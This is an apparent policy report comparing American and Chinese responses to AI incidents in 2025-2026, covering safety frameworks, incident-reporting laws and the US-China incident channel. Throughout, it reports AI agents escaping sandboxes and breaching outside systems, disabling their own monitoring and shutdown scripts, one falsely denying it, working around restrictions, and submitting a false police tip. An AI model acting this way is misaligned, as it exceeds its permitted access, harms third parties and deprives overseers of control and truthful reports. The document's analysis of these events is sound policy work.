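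The choice of translation affects what the article says about the cause of the danger, but not its warning about human survival. "Explosion" in Good's sense means AI improving AI, faster and faster, while "burst" could mean any rapid growth in what AI can do, much like the "leap" in Framework 2.0. The preface to Framework 3.0 is a clearer official Chinese description of Good's mechanism.

Five months earlier, Yang Jianlei (2026) had presented AI very differently in an essay for a sister journal, Hongqi Wengao. In line with Marxist theory, Yang called AI a new "tool of production" and rejected the idea that it was mysterious "digital life" or an all-powerful black box. Yang also described fear of machines replacing people as a misconception that could lead to strategic mistakes. The editors had invited three scholars to contribute, so the essay was not an official position either. But the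 two articles show that writers in the Party's theoretical press can disagree about what AI is.

Some Chinese companies were openly pursuing the self-improving AI that TC260 had warned about. Jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. A company with that outlook could see self-improving AI as a cheaper way to do research and not expect it to go far beyond human control.

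### Whether the incidents changed the wording

The dates help to separate the influence of the incidents from other causes.

| Wording | Incident it may reflect | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI that copies itself and seeks power (Framework 1.0, 2024) | None | Earlier research and debate |
| Sudden leap in intelligence (Framework 2.0, 2025) | None of those in 2026 | Rapid progress in AI |
| AI "always" under human control (Xi, 17 July 2026) | Probably none | Xi's earlier calls for monitoring and early warning |
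| Models that break out of tests and enter real systems (Framework 3.0) | The Hugging Face attack | None that fits as well |
| A "self-accelerating" trend (Framework 3.0) | No single one | Reports of AI helping to build AI |
| Intelligence explosion and human survival (Qiushi, November 2026) | Possibly the summer's escapes | Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0; the meeting with Trump |

Xi cannot have been responding to news of the July escape. Hugging Face had announced the attack the day before he spoke, but nobody outside OpenAI knew until 21 July that OpenAI's agents were responsible. He may have known about smaller failures, such as those of OpenClaw.

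Two articles on Qiushi's website, published five days apart, give a rough before-and-after comparison. On 19 July the site's commentator explained Xi's wish for AI to run both fast and steadily. He wrote that "stability without speed is stagnation" and that speed without stability is a gamble. He listed biased algorithms, people seeing only one point of view, and the abuse of data as risks, but didn't discuss AI escaping human control.

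On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Zhong Yan opened an article on the same site by saying that something people had long worried about had finally happened. Zhong explained Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make paper clips uses up the whole planet. The article quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI gets completely out of control, and LeCun's reply that people project their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction.

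The incident clearly changed what one official website would publish. But the two writers had different assignments, and Zhong, writing about an escape, would naturally mention the subject. Zhong also used the incident to argue that America's market-led approach neglects safety, and called for AI governance to speed up alongside AI development. The article's attention to loss of control may therefore partly reflect a wish to criticize the United States.

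The incidents most clearly changed how the framework presents the risk. In 2024 it described something that future AI might do, but by 2026 it included things that models had reportedly done, listed beside hallucinations in the first chapter on risks. This change fits Sheehan's description of people who update as evidence arrives, although the 2024 scenario does not.

### How incremental China still looks

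Chinese officials and their advisers have written about power-seeking AI since 2024 and about recursive self-improvement since 2026. A Party journal has linked runaway AI to human survival. These documents rule out the strongest version of the claim that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. Thompson notes that several AI experts had long insisted on this claim.

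These documents are weaker evidence against the idea that China governs AI step by step. None of them proposes a limit on how capable a model may become or how fast companies may develop it. They propose monitoring, grading, early warning, emergency response and more research, which a government could adopt without believing in superintelligence. They also raise other fears. In her column in The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke wrote that Beijing's more immediate nightmare is that AI could help people tear society apart. The order of Chen's six risks is consistent with her view.

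Amodei's warning has not slowed American companies either, and the American president called it a hoax. Both countries' actions look incremental. China's case is unusual because the concern appears in guidance from its regulator, while the most explicit American warnings came from companies and their employees.

A binding standard would be stronger evidence of a change than another speech or article. Officials have had one chance to write one, when they turned TC260's 2024 requirements for chatbots into a national standard, but the first draft left out long-term risks such as models that copy themselves. Version 3.0 now gives the committee a longer list of dangerous behaviour, with real examples, to use in writing the next standard.

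## Incident reporting rules and the US-China incident channel

California and China already have binding rules on reporting incidents, and New York's take effect in January 2027. These rules show which incidents lawmakers and regulators most wanted to know about. They also matter for the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026, because a government can only warn another about incidents it knows of.

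### What California and New York ask of developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the largest AI models. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

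- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

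The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If an AI agent escaped human control and broke one person's arm, the incident would still be reportable, but if it caused $900 million in damage without injuring anyone, it probably would not be.

Only the deception clause covers cases where no harm has happened yet. It is also the closest to Bostrom's worry, since it concerns a model that works against its makers. California separately requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. This gives officials some information about models that a company never releases.

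From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its definition of an incident closely follows California's after amendments negotiated by Governor Kathy Hochul. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader definition, which included a model acting without a user's request, provided this showed an increased risk of critical harm. That definition would have fit the escapes of summer 2026 much better.

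### What China asks of network operators

China's main incident reporting rules are the CAC's measures on national cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. They define an incident as anything that damages a network, its data or its services and harms the state, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a software fault, human error or a natural disaster, so the rules apply whether or not AI was involved.

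The operator of the affected network sorts the incident into one of four grades and must report any in the upper three. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell their sector's regulator and the police. Central government bodies have two hours, and most other operators have four hours to tell the provincial branch of the CAC. An incident reaches the lowest reportable grade if it leaks the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $725,000).

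Under these rules, the Chinese authorities would learn within hours of an attack that caused $900 million in losses, even if it hurt nobody. The rules would not apply to a model that deceived its developer in a laboratory unless it also damaged a network.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI also require providers that discover illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Providers must report users who break the law with their service as well. A Chinese company must therefore tell regulators if its chatbot produces banned political material, but these rules do not mention a model that switches off its own monitoring.

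This contrast fits the two framings well, but it partly comes from comparing an American AI law with a Chinese cybersecurity law. The United States has cybersecurity reporting laws too. In 2022, for instance, Congress ordered a system under which operators of critical infrastructure would report serious attacks within 72 hours. The two sides differ more clearly in the rules they wrote specifically for AI. California requires reports about catastrophe and deception, while China requires reports about illegal content and illegal use.

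### The Medicare breach under each set of rules

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

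The American deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that notices late can still report on time. Suppose OpenAI discovered the breach at noon on 1 September.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Would the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | OpenAI, to the Office of Emergency Services | 16 September | Probably not, without death, injury or deception of OpenAI |
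| New York's RAISE Act, if already in force | OpenAI, to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Noon on 4 September | Probably not, for the same reasons |
| China's cybersecurity rules, if the portal were Chinese | The portal's operator, to its regulator and the police, or to a cybersecurity office | One to four hours after it learned of the breach | Only if the damage reached a reportable grade, which "minor" effects suggest it did not |

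None of these rules would have required OpenAI to notify Australia. A shorter deadline would not have fixed this, since New York's is only 12 days shorter than California's and both laws exclude most incidents of this kind. China's deadlines are much shorter still, but they depend on the victim noticing the intrusion. A more useful rule would require developers to notify the owner of any outside system their agents enter without permission, however small the damage.

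Anthropic had similar delays. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

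In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. California's law probably did not require a report here either, though it might have if officers had believed the tip and someone had been hurt in an arrest.

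Fortune also reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases that come closer to what California's deception clause covers. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

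The case with the false denial was reportable only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI is the first to judge that. A company that settles on the benign explanation has no duty to report, even though outside experts would most want to examine unexplained cases. California also keeps the reports it receives out of public records. The public therefore learned more from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure than it would have from a mandatory report.

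### Two records of the September agreement

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed on a communication channel for "SI incidents". According to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

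Xinhua's Chinese-language list of eight results from the visit includes the same two arrangements as its seventh point, but describes them as a dialogue on *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, and a channel for AI incidents. The list does not mention superintelligence or an agreement to rename anything. Xinhua's English-language *Urgent* (2026) also uses "AI" throughout.

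The American name is little evidence of American fears, because Trump already preferred "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. Ten days before the visit, he had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. On the first day of talks he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

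Xi used the more modest name and spoke more directly about control. He told Trump that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". In his briefing on the visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated this and added Xi's view that the two countries should draw on their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. But Wang said the purpose of the dialogue was to exchange views on risks and benefits and to prevent people from misusing AI, and he didn't mention AI that acts against everyone's wishes.

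At this summit, the US government talked about superintelligence but resisted limits, while China asked for human control and avoided the word "superintelligence." Sheehan's contrast between the two countries predicts their vocabulary but not their positions. Xi's request was easy to make, since he committed China to no particular limit and already had more legal power over Chinese AI companies than Trump had over American ones.

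The agreement went only slightly beyond earlier commitments. At their Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi had already agreed to a dialogue between their governments, and in September they set a date for it and added the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries.

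### What would count as an "SI incident"

Neither government has published a definition of "SI". The White House evidently meant something broader than AI far beyond the best human minds, since under that definition there would have been nothing to report through the channel in 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what the two sides would tell each other.

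The talks before the summit, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on the channel, are the best evidence of American intentions. According to Stan, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. That definition would cover an AI-run attack on a power grid, but not Kimi K3 looking up answers on the internet, and probably not the Medicare breach.

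Chinese officials may want a different list. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed political rumours spread with deepfakes and automated accounts first among six AI risks. If an American model produced a flood of such rumours about the Communist Party, Chinese security officials might call it an AI incident, while Americans would probably see it as a matter of free speech. The two sides would more easily agree to include attacks on hospitals, ports and electricity supplies.

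Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who later criticised Amodei's essay in Global Times, argued in May that governments may find it harder to tell a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI becomes more autonomous (Xiao, 2026, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*). She wrote that this ambiguity could itself be destabilising in a crisis. A channel would be most valuable for incidents of this kind.

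Suppose an AI agent escapes during a test at an American company and breaks into a Chinese port's computers, stopping the cranes. The port's operator would have to report the incident to its regulator and the police within an hour. Chinese investigators would see an attack coming from American servers and might suspect the US military. If Washington could quickly explain that a test had gone wrong and that the company had shut the agent down, Beijing would have less reason to retaliate.

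But American officials might have no useful information to give when Beijing calls, even if they answer promptly and truthfully. The company itself might take a week to notice, as OpenAI did in July. Even if it noticed at once, SB 53 would not require it to report the attack on the port if nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion. If the company did report it, California could pass the information to the federal government but would not have to.

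China's cybersecurity rules also leave a gap, because they cover networks in China and so would not require a Chinese developer to report that its agent had broken into an American hospital's network. For an incident channel to work, each country would have to learn about its own developers' accidents abroad, and neither country's rules reliably ensure that.

Beijing would also have to believe the explanation. A state that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. Records of the agent's actions would make an honest account more convincing, much as the agents' logs helped outside investigators explain the Hugging Face attack. But a company might refuse to share those records with a rival power because they would also reveal what its newest model could do.

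### "Joint guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI, according to a post by jacquesthibs. The post's title quotes Trump's remark that superintelligence "may be too super".

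Trump may have been referring to the understanding on military AI that Bessent described the same day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, includes two versions of it from Bessent: that people must take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that neither side may launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

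The first promise is far broader than the second. If a general orders an attack and sends out drones that choose their own targets, the human decision to launch satisfies the second promise, but the drones' later decisions would break the first. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

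China's account of the meeting contains no such promise. In Xinhua's record, Xi addresses AI in one sentence, after drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI *anquan* risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The record does not mention guardrails, military AI, the incident channel or the dialogue session due that month.

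The word "superintelligence" (*chaoji zhineng*) appears in the Chinese record only in the summary of Trump's remarks. He wanted more cooperation in "agricultural products, energy, superintelligence and other fields", a list in which superintelligence looks like another business opportunity.

The 2026 understanding that Bessent described does not appear in Xinhua's account, which is a good reason to treat it as less settled. When Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in their official accounts, and the 2026 understanding would apply to far more weapons. Chinese records of such meetings are often brief, though, so the omission does not prove that Bessent invented the understanding.

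### The case for modest talks

Most specialists who support talks want less than a treaty. In July 2026, Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* proposed "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own AI because it considers this necessary for its own security, whatever the other does. The two would meet to share some information about new threats and about ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or escaping an operator's control.

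One objection is that explaining how to test for an ability can help the other side build it. Sheehan accepts this and proposes weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to adopt it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would often be arguing about rough guesses. Sheehan suggests that the two sides could discuss their general approaches to testing if technical exchanges prove too risky.

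Sheehan does not expect the two governments to trust each other, but he argues that a conversation can still show whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. An official who claims to test for loss of control should be able to explain what the tests look for and what happens when a model fails. A good answer would make American officials less likely to assume that China is ignoring safety to win, though it would not prove that China acts on the test results.

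In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also favour a limited technical exchange without negotiations. They would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the agenda. They want technical experts to sit beside senior officials because a 2024 meeting between the two governments in Geneva stalled. Xiao similarly proposes more discussion among experts, joint work on how to test models, and better communication about major incidents.

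Both countries could learn from such talks. Sheehan says research on the safety of the most advanced models has deeper roots in the United States, while China has years of experience in registering and testing AI products without dramatically slowing innovation. Chinese companies could also disclose much more, since only five of the country's ten leading model developers published safety test results with any release in the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026).

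In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, written for Carnegie, Jeffrey Prescott was less patient than Sheehan and warned that people might remember the summit as a "fatal blunder". If AI is advancing as fast as Amodei claims, a dialogue that spends a year agreeing on terms could finish too late. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

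### The fear of containment

Chinese commentators publicly voiced suspicion of the talks before the Washington summit. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, Thorbecke reported. Xi had linked safety and containment in a July speech, calling for human control of AI and opposing "overstretching the national security concept". Other Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI even while seeking dialogue, according to Asia Times.

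On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent remotely in foreign data centres. Amodei had asked for similar measures in September. After the meeting, Bessent said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

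Washington had been limiting chip sales to China for years, and nothing suggests that the safety talks caused the new restrictions. But Yuyuan Tantian's warning does point to a practical problem with exchanging test results. If Chinese officials told American officials that a Chinese open-weight model was good at hacking, the Americans could use this to argue for banning it. They would have both a legitimate safety reason and a commercial one, and the Chinese could not tell which had mattered more.

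Sheehan would keep chips out of the talks altogether. He thinks a country that improves safety only in return for looser export controls will do it half-heartedly, and that the United States should walk away if looser controls are all China wants. Thorbecke agrees that neither side should trade chips for safety promises. American officials see this as a neutral rule that keeps a trade dispute from spoiling a safety discussion. Chinese officials may find it less neutral because it leaves in place the existing controls, which Chen's essay lists among the AI risks to China's security.

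The two governments could still exchange information that would be hard to use against either of them. They could start with a definition of an incident, the names of the officials who would take a call, and a deadline for the first reply. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

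## What the cases show together: responses compared and explained

In seven episodes in 2025 and 2026, Americans and Chinese often disagreed about what had gone wrong, but neither government chose to slow AI development.

| Episode | Fault named by Americans | Fault named by Chinese speakers | Who responded, and how | Superintelligence invoked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude spying campaign | A Chinese state-backed group that deceived the model (Anthropic) | None; the embassy denied involvement | Anthropic banned accounts and notified victims | No |
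| OpenClaw and Moltbook | Careless installation and too much access (security specialists) | Weak default settings, excessive permissions, malicious plug-ins (MIIT, CNCERT) | Chinese agencies issued warnings, office bans and guidelines, while local governments offered subsidies; Americans mostly gave advice | In effect, by Musk and Karpathy; not by Chinese agencies |
| Mythos Preview | A hacking ability that would soon spread (Anthropic) | Hacking by the countries that own such models; closed technology (Chen Yixin) | Anthropic restricted access; the White House began vetting models; Chen proposed monitoring and faster legislation | Not by Chen; some Americans saw a loss of control in its sandbox escape |
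| Attack on Hugging Face | Training that rewarded cheating, weak containment, missed warnings | America's closed approach (Global Times); systems too complex to supervise (Zhang Yue) | OpenAI paused some training and tightened its tests; Framework 3.0 described a similar escape | Rarely by name; many Americans spoke of loss of control |
| Kimi K3's escape | A leaky sandbox and an unrestrained model | Configuration errors, made worse by strong models (QbitAI) | Frontier Security published its finding; early coverage mentions no action by Chinese regulators | No |
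| Call to slow down | AI that speeds up its own development (Amodei); a "hoax" (Trump) | A plan to hold China back (Global Times) | Both governments refused; Anthropic promised access for outside evaluators | Yes, by Coxon and Hubinger; Global Times mentioned loss of control |
| Incident channel | Incidents that threaten national security | Misuse of AI (Wang Yi) | Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue and a channel | Only in the American name |

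### Regularities and exceptions

The two countries differed less in their practical advice than in their language. Karpathy and China's emergency response team both told people to isolate OpenClaw, and reporters in both countries blamed a careless setup for K3's escape. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised better isolation and monitoring, which Chinese agencies had been recommending to OpenClaw users since the spring.

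The countries differed more in who acted first. Chinese ministries and security agencies led the response to OpenClaw, whereas American companies usually announced their own models' failures and chose the first remedies. Lawfare describes AI in China as "first and foremost" a state-led initiative, which would explain this difference regardless of beliefs about superintelligence. The K3 case is an exception, because a Chinese model escaped and Chinese regulators did not visibly respond.

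Rivalry mattered most when one country's technology or policy threatened the other, as with Mythos and Amodei's plan, and least with OpenClaw and K3. The Hugging Face attack is an exception, because Global Times turned a failure between two American companies into an argument about Chinese openness.

Warnings about superintelligence came mainly from American researchers and technology executives. American officials more often used the word for a prize to win, or simply as a name for AI. The best-known Chinese warning is the Qiushi article. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described another in the Financial Times in November 2026. It is a September report linked to the CAC that, according to Sacks, covers dangers ranging from attacks on infrastructure to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. The report also calls for testing before release. Sacks thought a reader could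 easily mistake it for an American or European safety memo.

### How the same incident can move two people differently

A short calculation shows how a framing could change a response. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of anyone's real beliefs.

Two observers hear that an AI agent has broken out of a test. Both think such an incident is three times as likely if loss of control is a near danger as if it is not. They differ only in how probable they thought the danger was beforehand. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, each should multiply their prior odds of the danger by three.

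- **Starting at 20%.** The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by three gives 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43%.
- **Starting at 2%.** The odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.020. Multiplying by three gives about 0.061, which is a probability of 0.061 ÷ 1.061, or about 6%.

Both observers reason correctly, and the incident is equally strong evidence for each, but one's estimate of the danger rises by 23 percentage points and the other's by only 4. If each would support slowing AI down once their estimate passed 25%, the incident would change only the first observer's mind about policy.

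Further incidents would narrow the disagreement. The observer who started at 2% would reach about 36% after three independent incidents of this kind and about 62% after a fourth. The real incidents of summer 2026 were less informative because they were not independent. Many involved agents from the same company, and Anthropic looked for its own cases after OpenAI had disclosed one.

The observers could also disagree about the factor of three. Someone who thinks Frontier left its sandbox open would expect almost any capable agent to get out, whether or not loss of control is near, so K3's escape should barely change their estimate. This may be one reason the escape caused so little alarm in either country.

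The calculation leaves out a more basic difference in which hypotheses people consider at all. An engineer who asks only which setting was wrong will stop after finding one. However many incidents occur, the engineer can't come to see another explanation as more likely until someone suggests it. China's 2024 framework already included the possibility of AI that seeks power, so the incidents of 2026 could be recognised as possible examples. A technician who followed the OpenClaw warnings might not have made that connection.

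People who agree on the probability of catastrophe may still respond differently. According to the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, Sam Altman said in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade would be "unacceptable", and that he could pause training if necessary. A Chinese official who believed the risk was 10% might still reject a pause that left the United States ahead.

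### The AGI anchor

If AGI anchors American thinking, as Sheehan says, we would expect Americans, but not Chinese leaders, to connect very different incidents with the approach of superintelligence. The reactions to Moltbook and to Jacob Coxon's resignation fit this well. The reactions to K3 do not, and neither does the White House's response to Mythos, which concerned hacking. Trump's "hoax" remark is the clearest counterexample. Sheehan's claim describes American AI researchers and executives much better than the American government.

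Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk suggested to Thompson that the anchor came from science fiction. He thinks the people building AI in the West grew up on stories about life after AGI, such as Iain M. Banks's novels, and believe they are building that future, though he called this "sort of a hot take". Coxon fits this description, since Nanfengchuang reports that he read Banks as a boy and saw in the novels a future where people had got AI right. But Coxon is only one researcher, and Banks's novels explain his hopes for superintelligence better than his fears.

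Di Dongsheng, a professor of international studies at Renmin University who often talks with Chinese officials, drew much the same contrast from the Chinese side in 2025. In *China's AI Strategy*, he likens American developers to Daoists seeking immortality and says they expect a large model to become godlike in a moment of sudden enlightenment. Chinese AI, he writes, is more like an experienced craftsman who keeps improving at particular jobs. He suspects that AI's abilities may keep approaching the American goal without ever reaching it.

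Di's contrast flatters China, and he admits that DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies are also pursuing general AI. In her introduction to the English translation, Rebecca Arcesati describes Xi's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems as "no less messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence. If she is right, Chinese leaders' thinking about AI also has an anchor, which is economic growth. This would help explain why local governments subsidised OpenClaw in the same week that regulators warned against it.

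### A gap in capability, or in what people can see

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered a simpler explanation five days after Amodei's essay. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) quotes him as saying that American companies may perceive a type of risk that Chinese AI developers cannot. He said Chinese developers may need to speed up until they "could also feel the risks from AI development".

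If weaker models explain the difference, Chinese concern should grow as Chinese models improve. The evidence partly supports this. Singer and Sheehan found in 2025 that Chinese policy follows the leaders' view of how strong China's technology is. Jie Cai, a former AI safety researcher at Tsinghua University, told The New York Times that many people in the Chinese industry still think AI is at a very early stage and its dangers are remote.

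But the Chinese model K3 was capable enough to leave a sandbox, and GLM-5.3, also Chinese, could reason about how training would change it. OpenClaw had caused trouble without an especially capable model. Chinese officials also reacted to dangers that only foreign models had shown. Chen Yixin took Mythos seriously although China had nothing like it, and Framework 3.0 drew its most worrying examples from abroad.

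Xu's point about visibility holds up better. He noted that Chinese models are mostly open, so outsiders can follow their progress, while American companies have much more computing power and "maybe only they themselves know where they are". Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. Chinese engineers could read OpenAI's report but could not directly observe misbehavior in its next model.

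Most Americans could not watch it either. If private evidence explains the alarm, the main divide should be between people inside the leading companies and everyone else, not between the two countries. This fits September 2026 quite well, when the starkest warnings came from Anthropic employees and many of the people who dismissed them, including Trump, had never worked at such a company. But insiders at one company influence each other, so their agreement may partly reflect shared expectations.

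Like Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Xu also has a commercial interest in developers speeding up. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the equipment needed to train advanced AI, and he said on the same day that it could not make enough to meet demand. The company expects as many as 900 billion active agents by 2035. His advice is also risky, because Chinese companies would confirm the danger only by building models that could cause it. Thorbecke calls acceleration "the wrong answer on both sides of the Pacific".

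### Confidence in the state's control

Lily Kuo of the New York Times looks to politics for an explanation in an article that The Straits Times reprinted as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). Silicon Valley fears an AI that nobody can stop, she writes, while Beijing might respond to one by unplugging it, shutting down the internet and rounding up those responsible. Kuo reports that many Chinese people find it almost unthinkable that the Communist Party could lose control of a technology. The Party brought the internet under control, and during the pandemic it locked down cities and tracked hundreds of millions of people. Afra Wang, a technology writer in Silicon Valley, asked how anyone could persuade such a government to fear a program inside a computer.

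A government with this confidence would likely respond to incidents with orders and bans and worry little about whether it could switch an AI off. The private notices that kept OpenClaw off office computers fit that expectation, but Framework 3.0 does not, because it warns about models that disabled their own shutdown scripts. Xi would also have had less reason to keep calling for human control if he thought China could take it for granted.

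*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, examines whether American officials could stop a runaway system by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough. Unless the company cooperated, the government would probably have to go through the courts.

Chinese officials would face fewer legal obstacles to cutting power, but the study also describes physical ones. Officials would first have to find the computers running the AI. Data centres also have backup power, which kept some of them running in two recent events after they lost grid power. Cutting power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials had already identified. If copies of a Chinese open-weight model were running in Brazil and Germany, Beijing's authority over its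 own cities would not stop them. Strong state control is therefore an advantage mainly after someone has noticed and located the problem.

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that the two countries are having different debates. In Lee's account, the American debate weighs safety against speed, meaning how fast AI should advance relative to people's ability to test and secure it. The Chinese debate weighs speed against control, meaning the Party's command over information, data and social order. Speed in the Chinese debate means how quickly people adopt AI as well as how quickly companies improve it.

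Lee links these aims to particular offices. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC lean towards control, while MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission lean towards speed. She acknowledges that the groups overlap. In the OpenClaw episode, for example, MIIT issued the first warning, and the CAC signed guidelines that promoted agents. China also has specialists in extreme risks, but Lee judges that they have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. She also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control over AI.

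Her explanation fits Chen's essay especially well, since Chen put political rumours first and proposed more Party leadership and domestic technology rather than a slower pace. It also fits Lee's account of Chinese companies, whose most pressing concern is usually a violation of political content rules, which could endanger the business long before any model became uncontrollable. It fits less well with Framework 3.0's passage on self-accelerating AI, which has little to do with censorship.

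Kuo and Lee seem to disagree, because Kuo describes a Party sure of its control and Lee describes one that fears losing it. Both can be right if the Party is confident about machines but anxious about people. One recent experiment suggests this distinction may not last. According to Thorbecke's column *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, researchers at Calif, a Californian security company, used AI tools to simulate a major breach of WeChat, the app much of China depends on for daily life. Tencent, WeChat's owner, has since dealt with the weakness. An autonomous attack of that kind would be both a technical loss of control and the sort of social disruption that Chen fears.

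### Suspicion of American motives

If Chinese speakers object mainly to American intentions, they should react calmly to warnings that require nothing of China and angrily to those that come with measures to hold it back. The September coverage closely fits this prediction. The Global Times report in Cowhig relayed the Anthropic researchers' fears without complaint, and the newspaper turned hostile only after Amodei asked for tighter chip controls.

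Even then, not all Chinese media turned hostile. On 17 September, three days after the Global Times editorial, Nanfengchuang published a long and serious account of Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the Hugging Face attack. The magazine warned in its headline that pulling the plug would not help. It explained Coxon's complaint that Anthropic understood the danger but felt it had to reach superintelligence before less responsible rivals did.

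Suspicion therefore explains the tone of official replies better than it explains what Chinese people believe about the risk. It does little to explain the response to OpenClaw, where no American was asking China for anything. Suspicion also exists on both sides. Sacks often hears Western commentators say that Americans want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Party. She says people use this claim as an excuse to block new safeguards in the United States.

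### A slower and more physical route to AGI

Zilan Qian, whose essay Thompson quotes, attributes the two countries' different pictures of AGI to the resources each already has. The United States has plenty of advanced chips, which fits its picture of a sudden explosion in software. China has fewer chips but a deep supply chain for robots, so it is better suited to a picture in which AGI develops more slowly through contact with the physical world. Robots break, need parts and take time to experiment with, so people who expect AGI to come this way have less reason to fear an overnight explosion.

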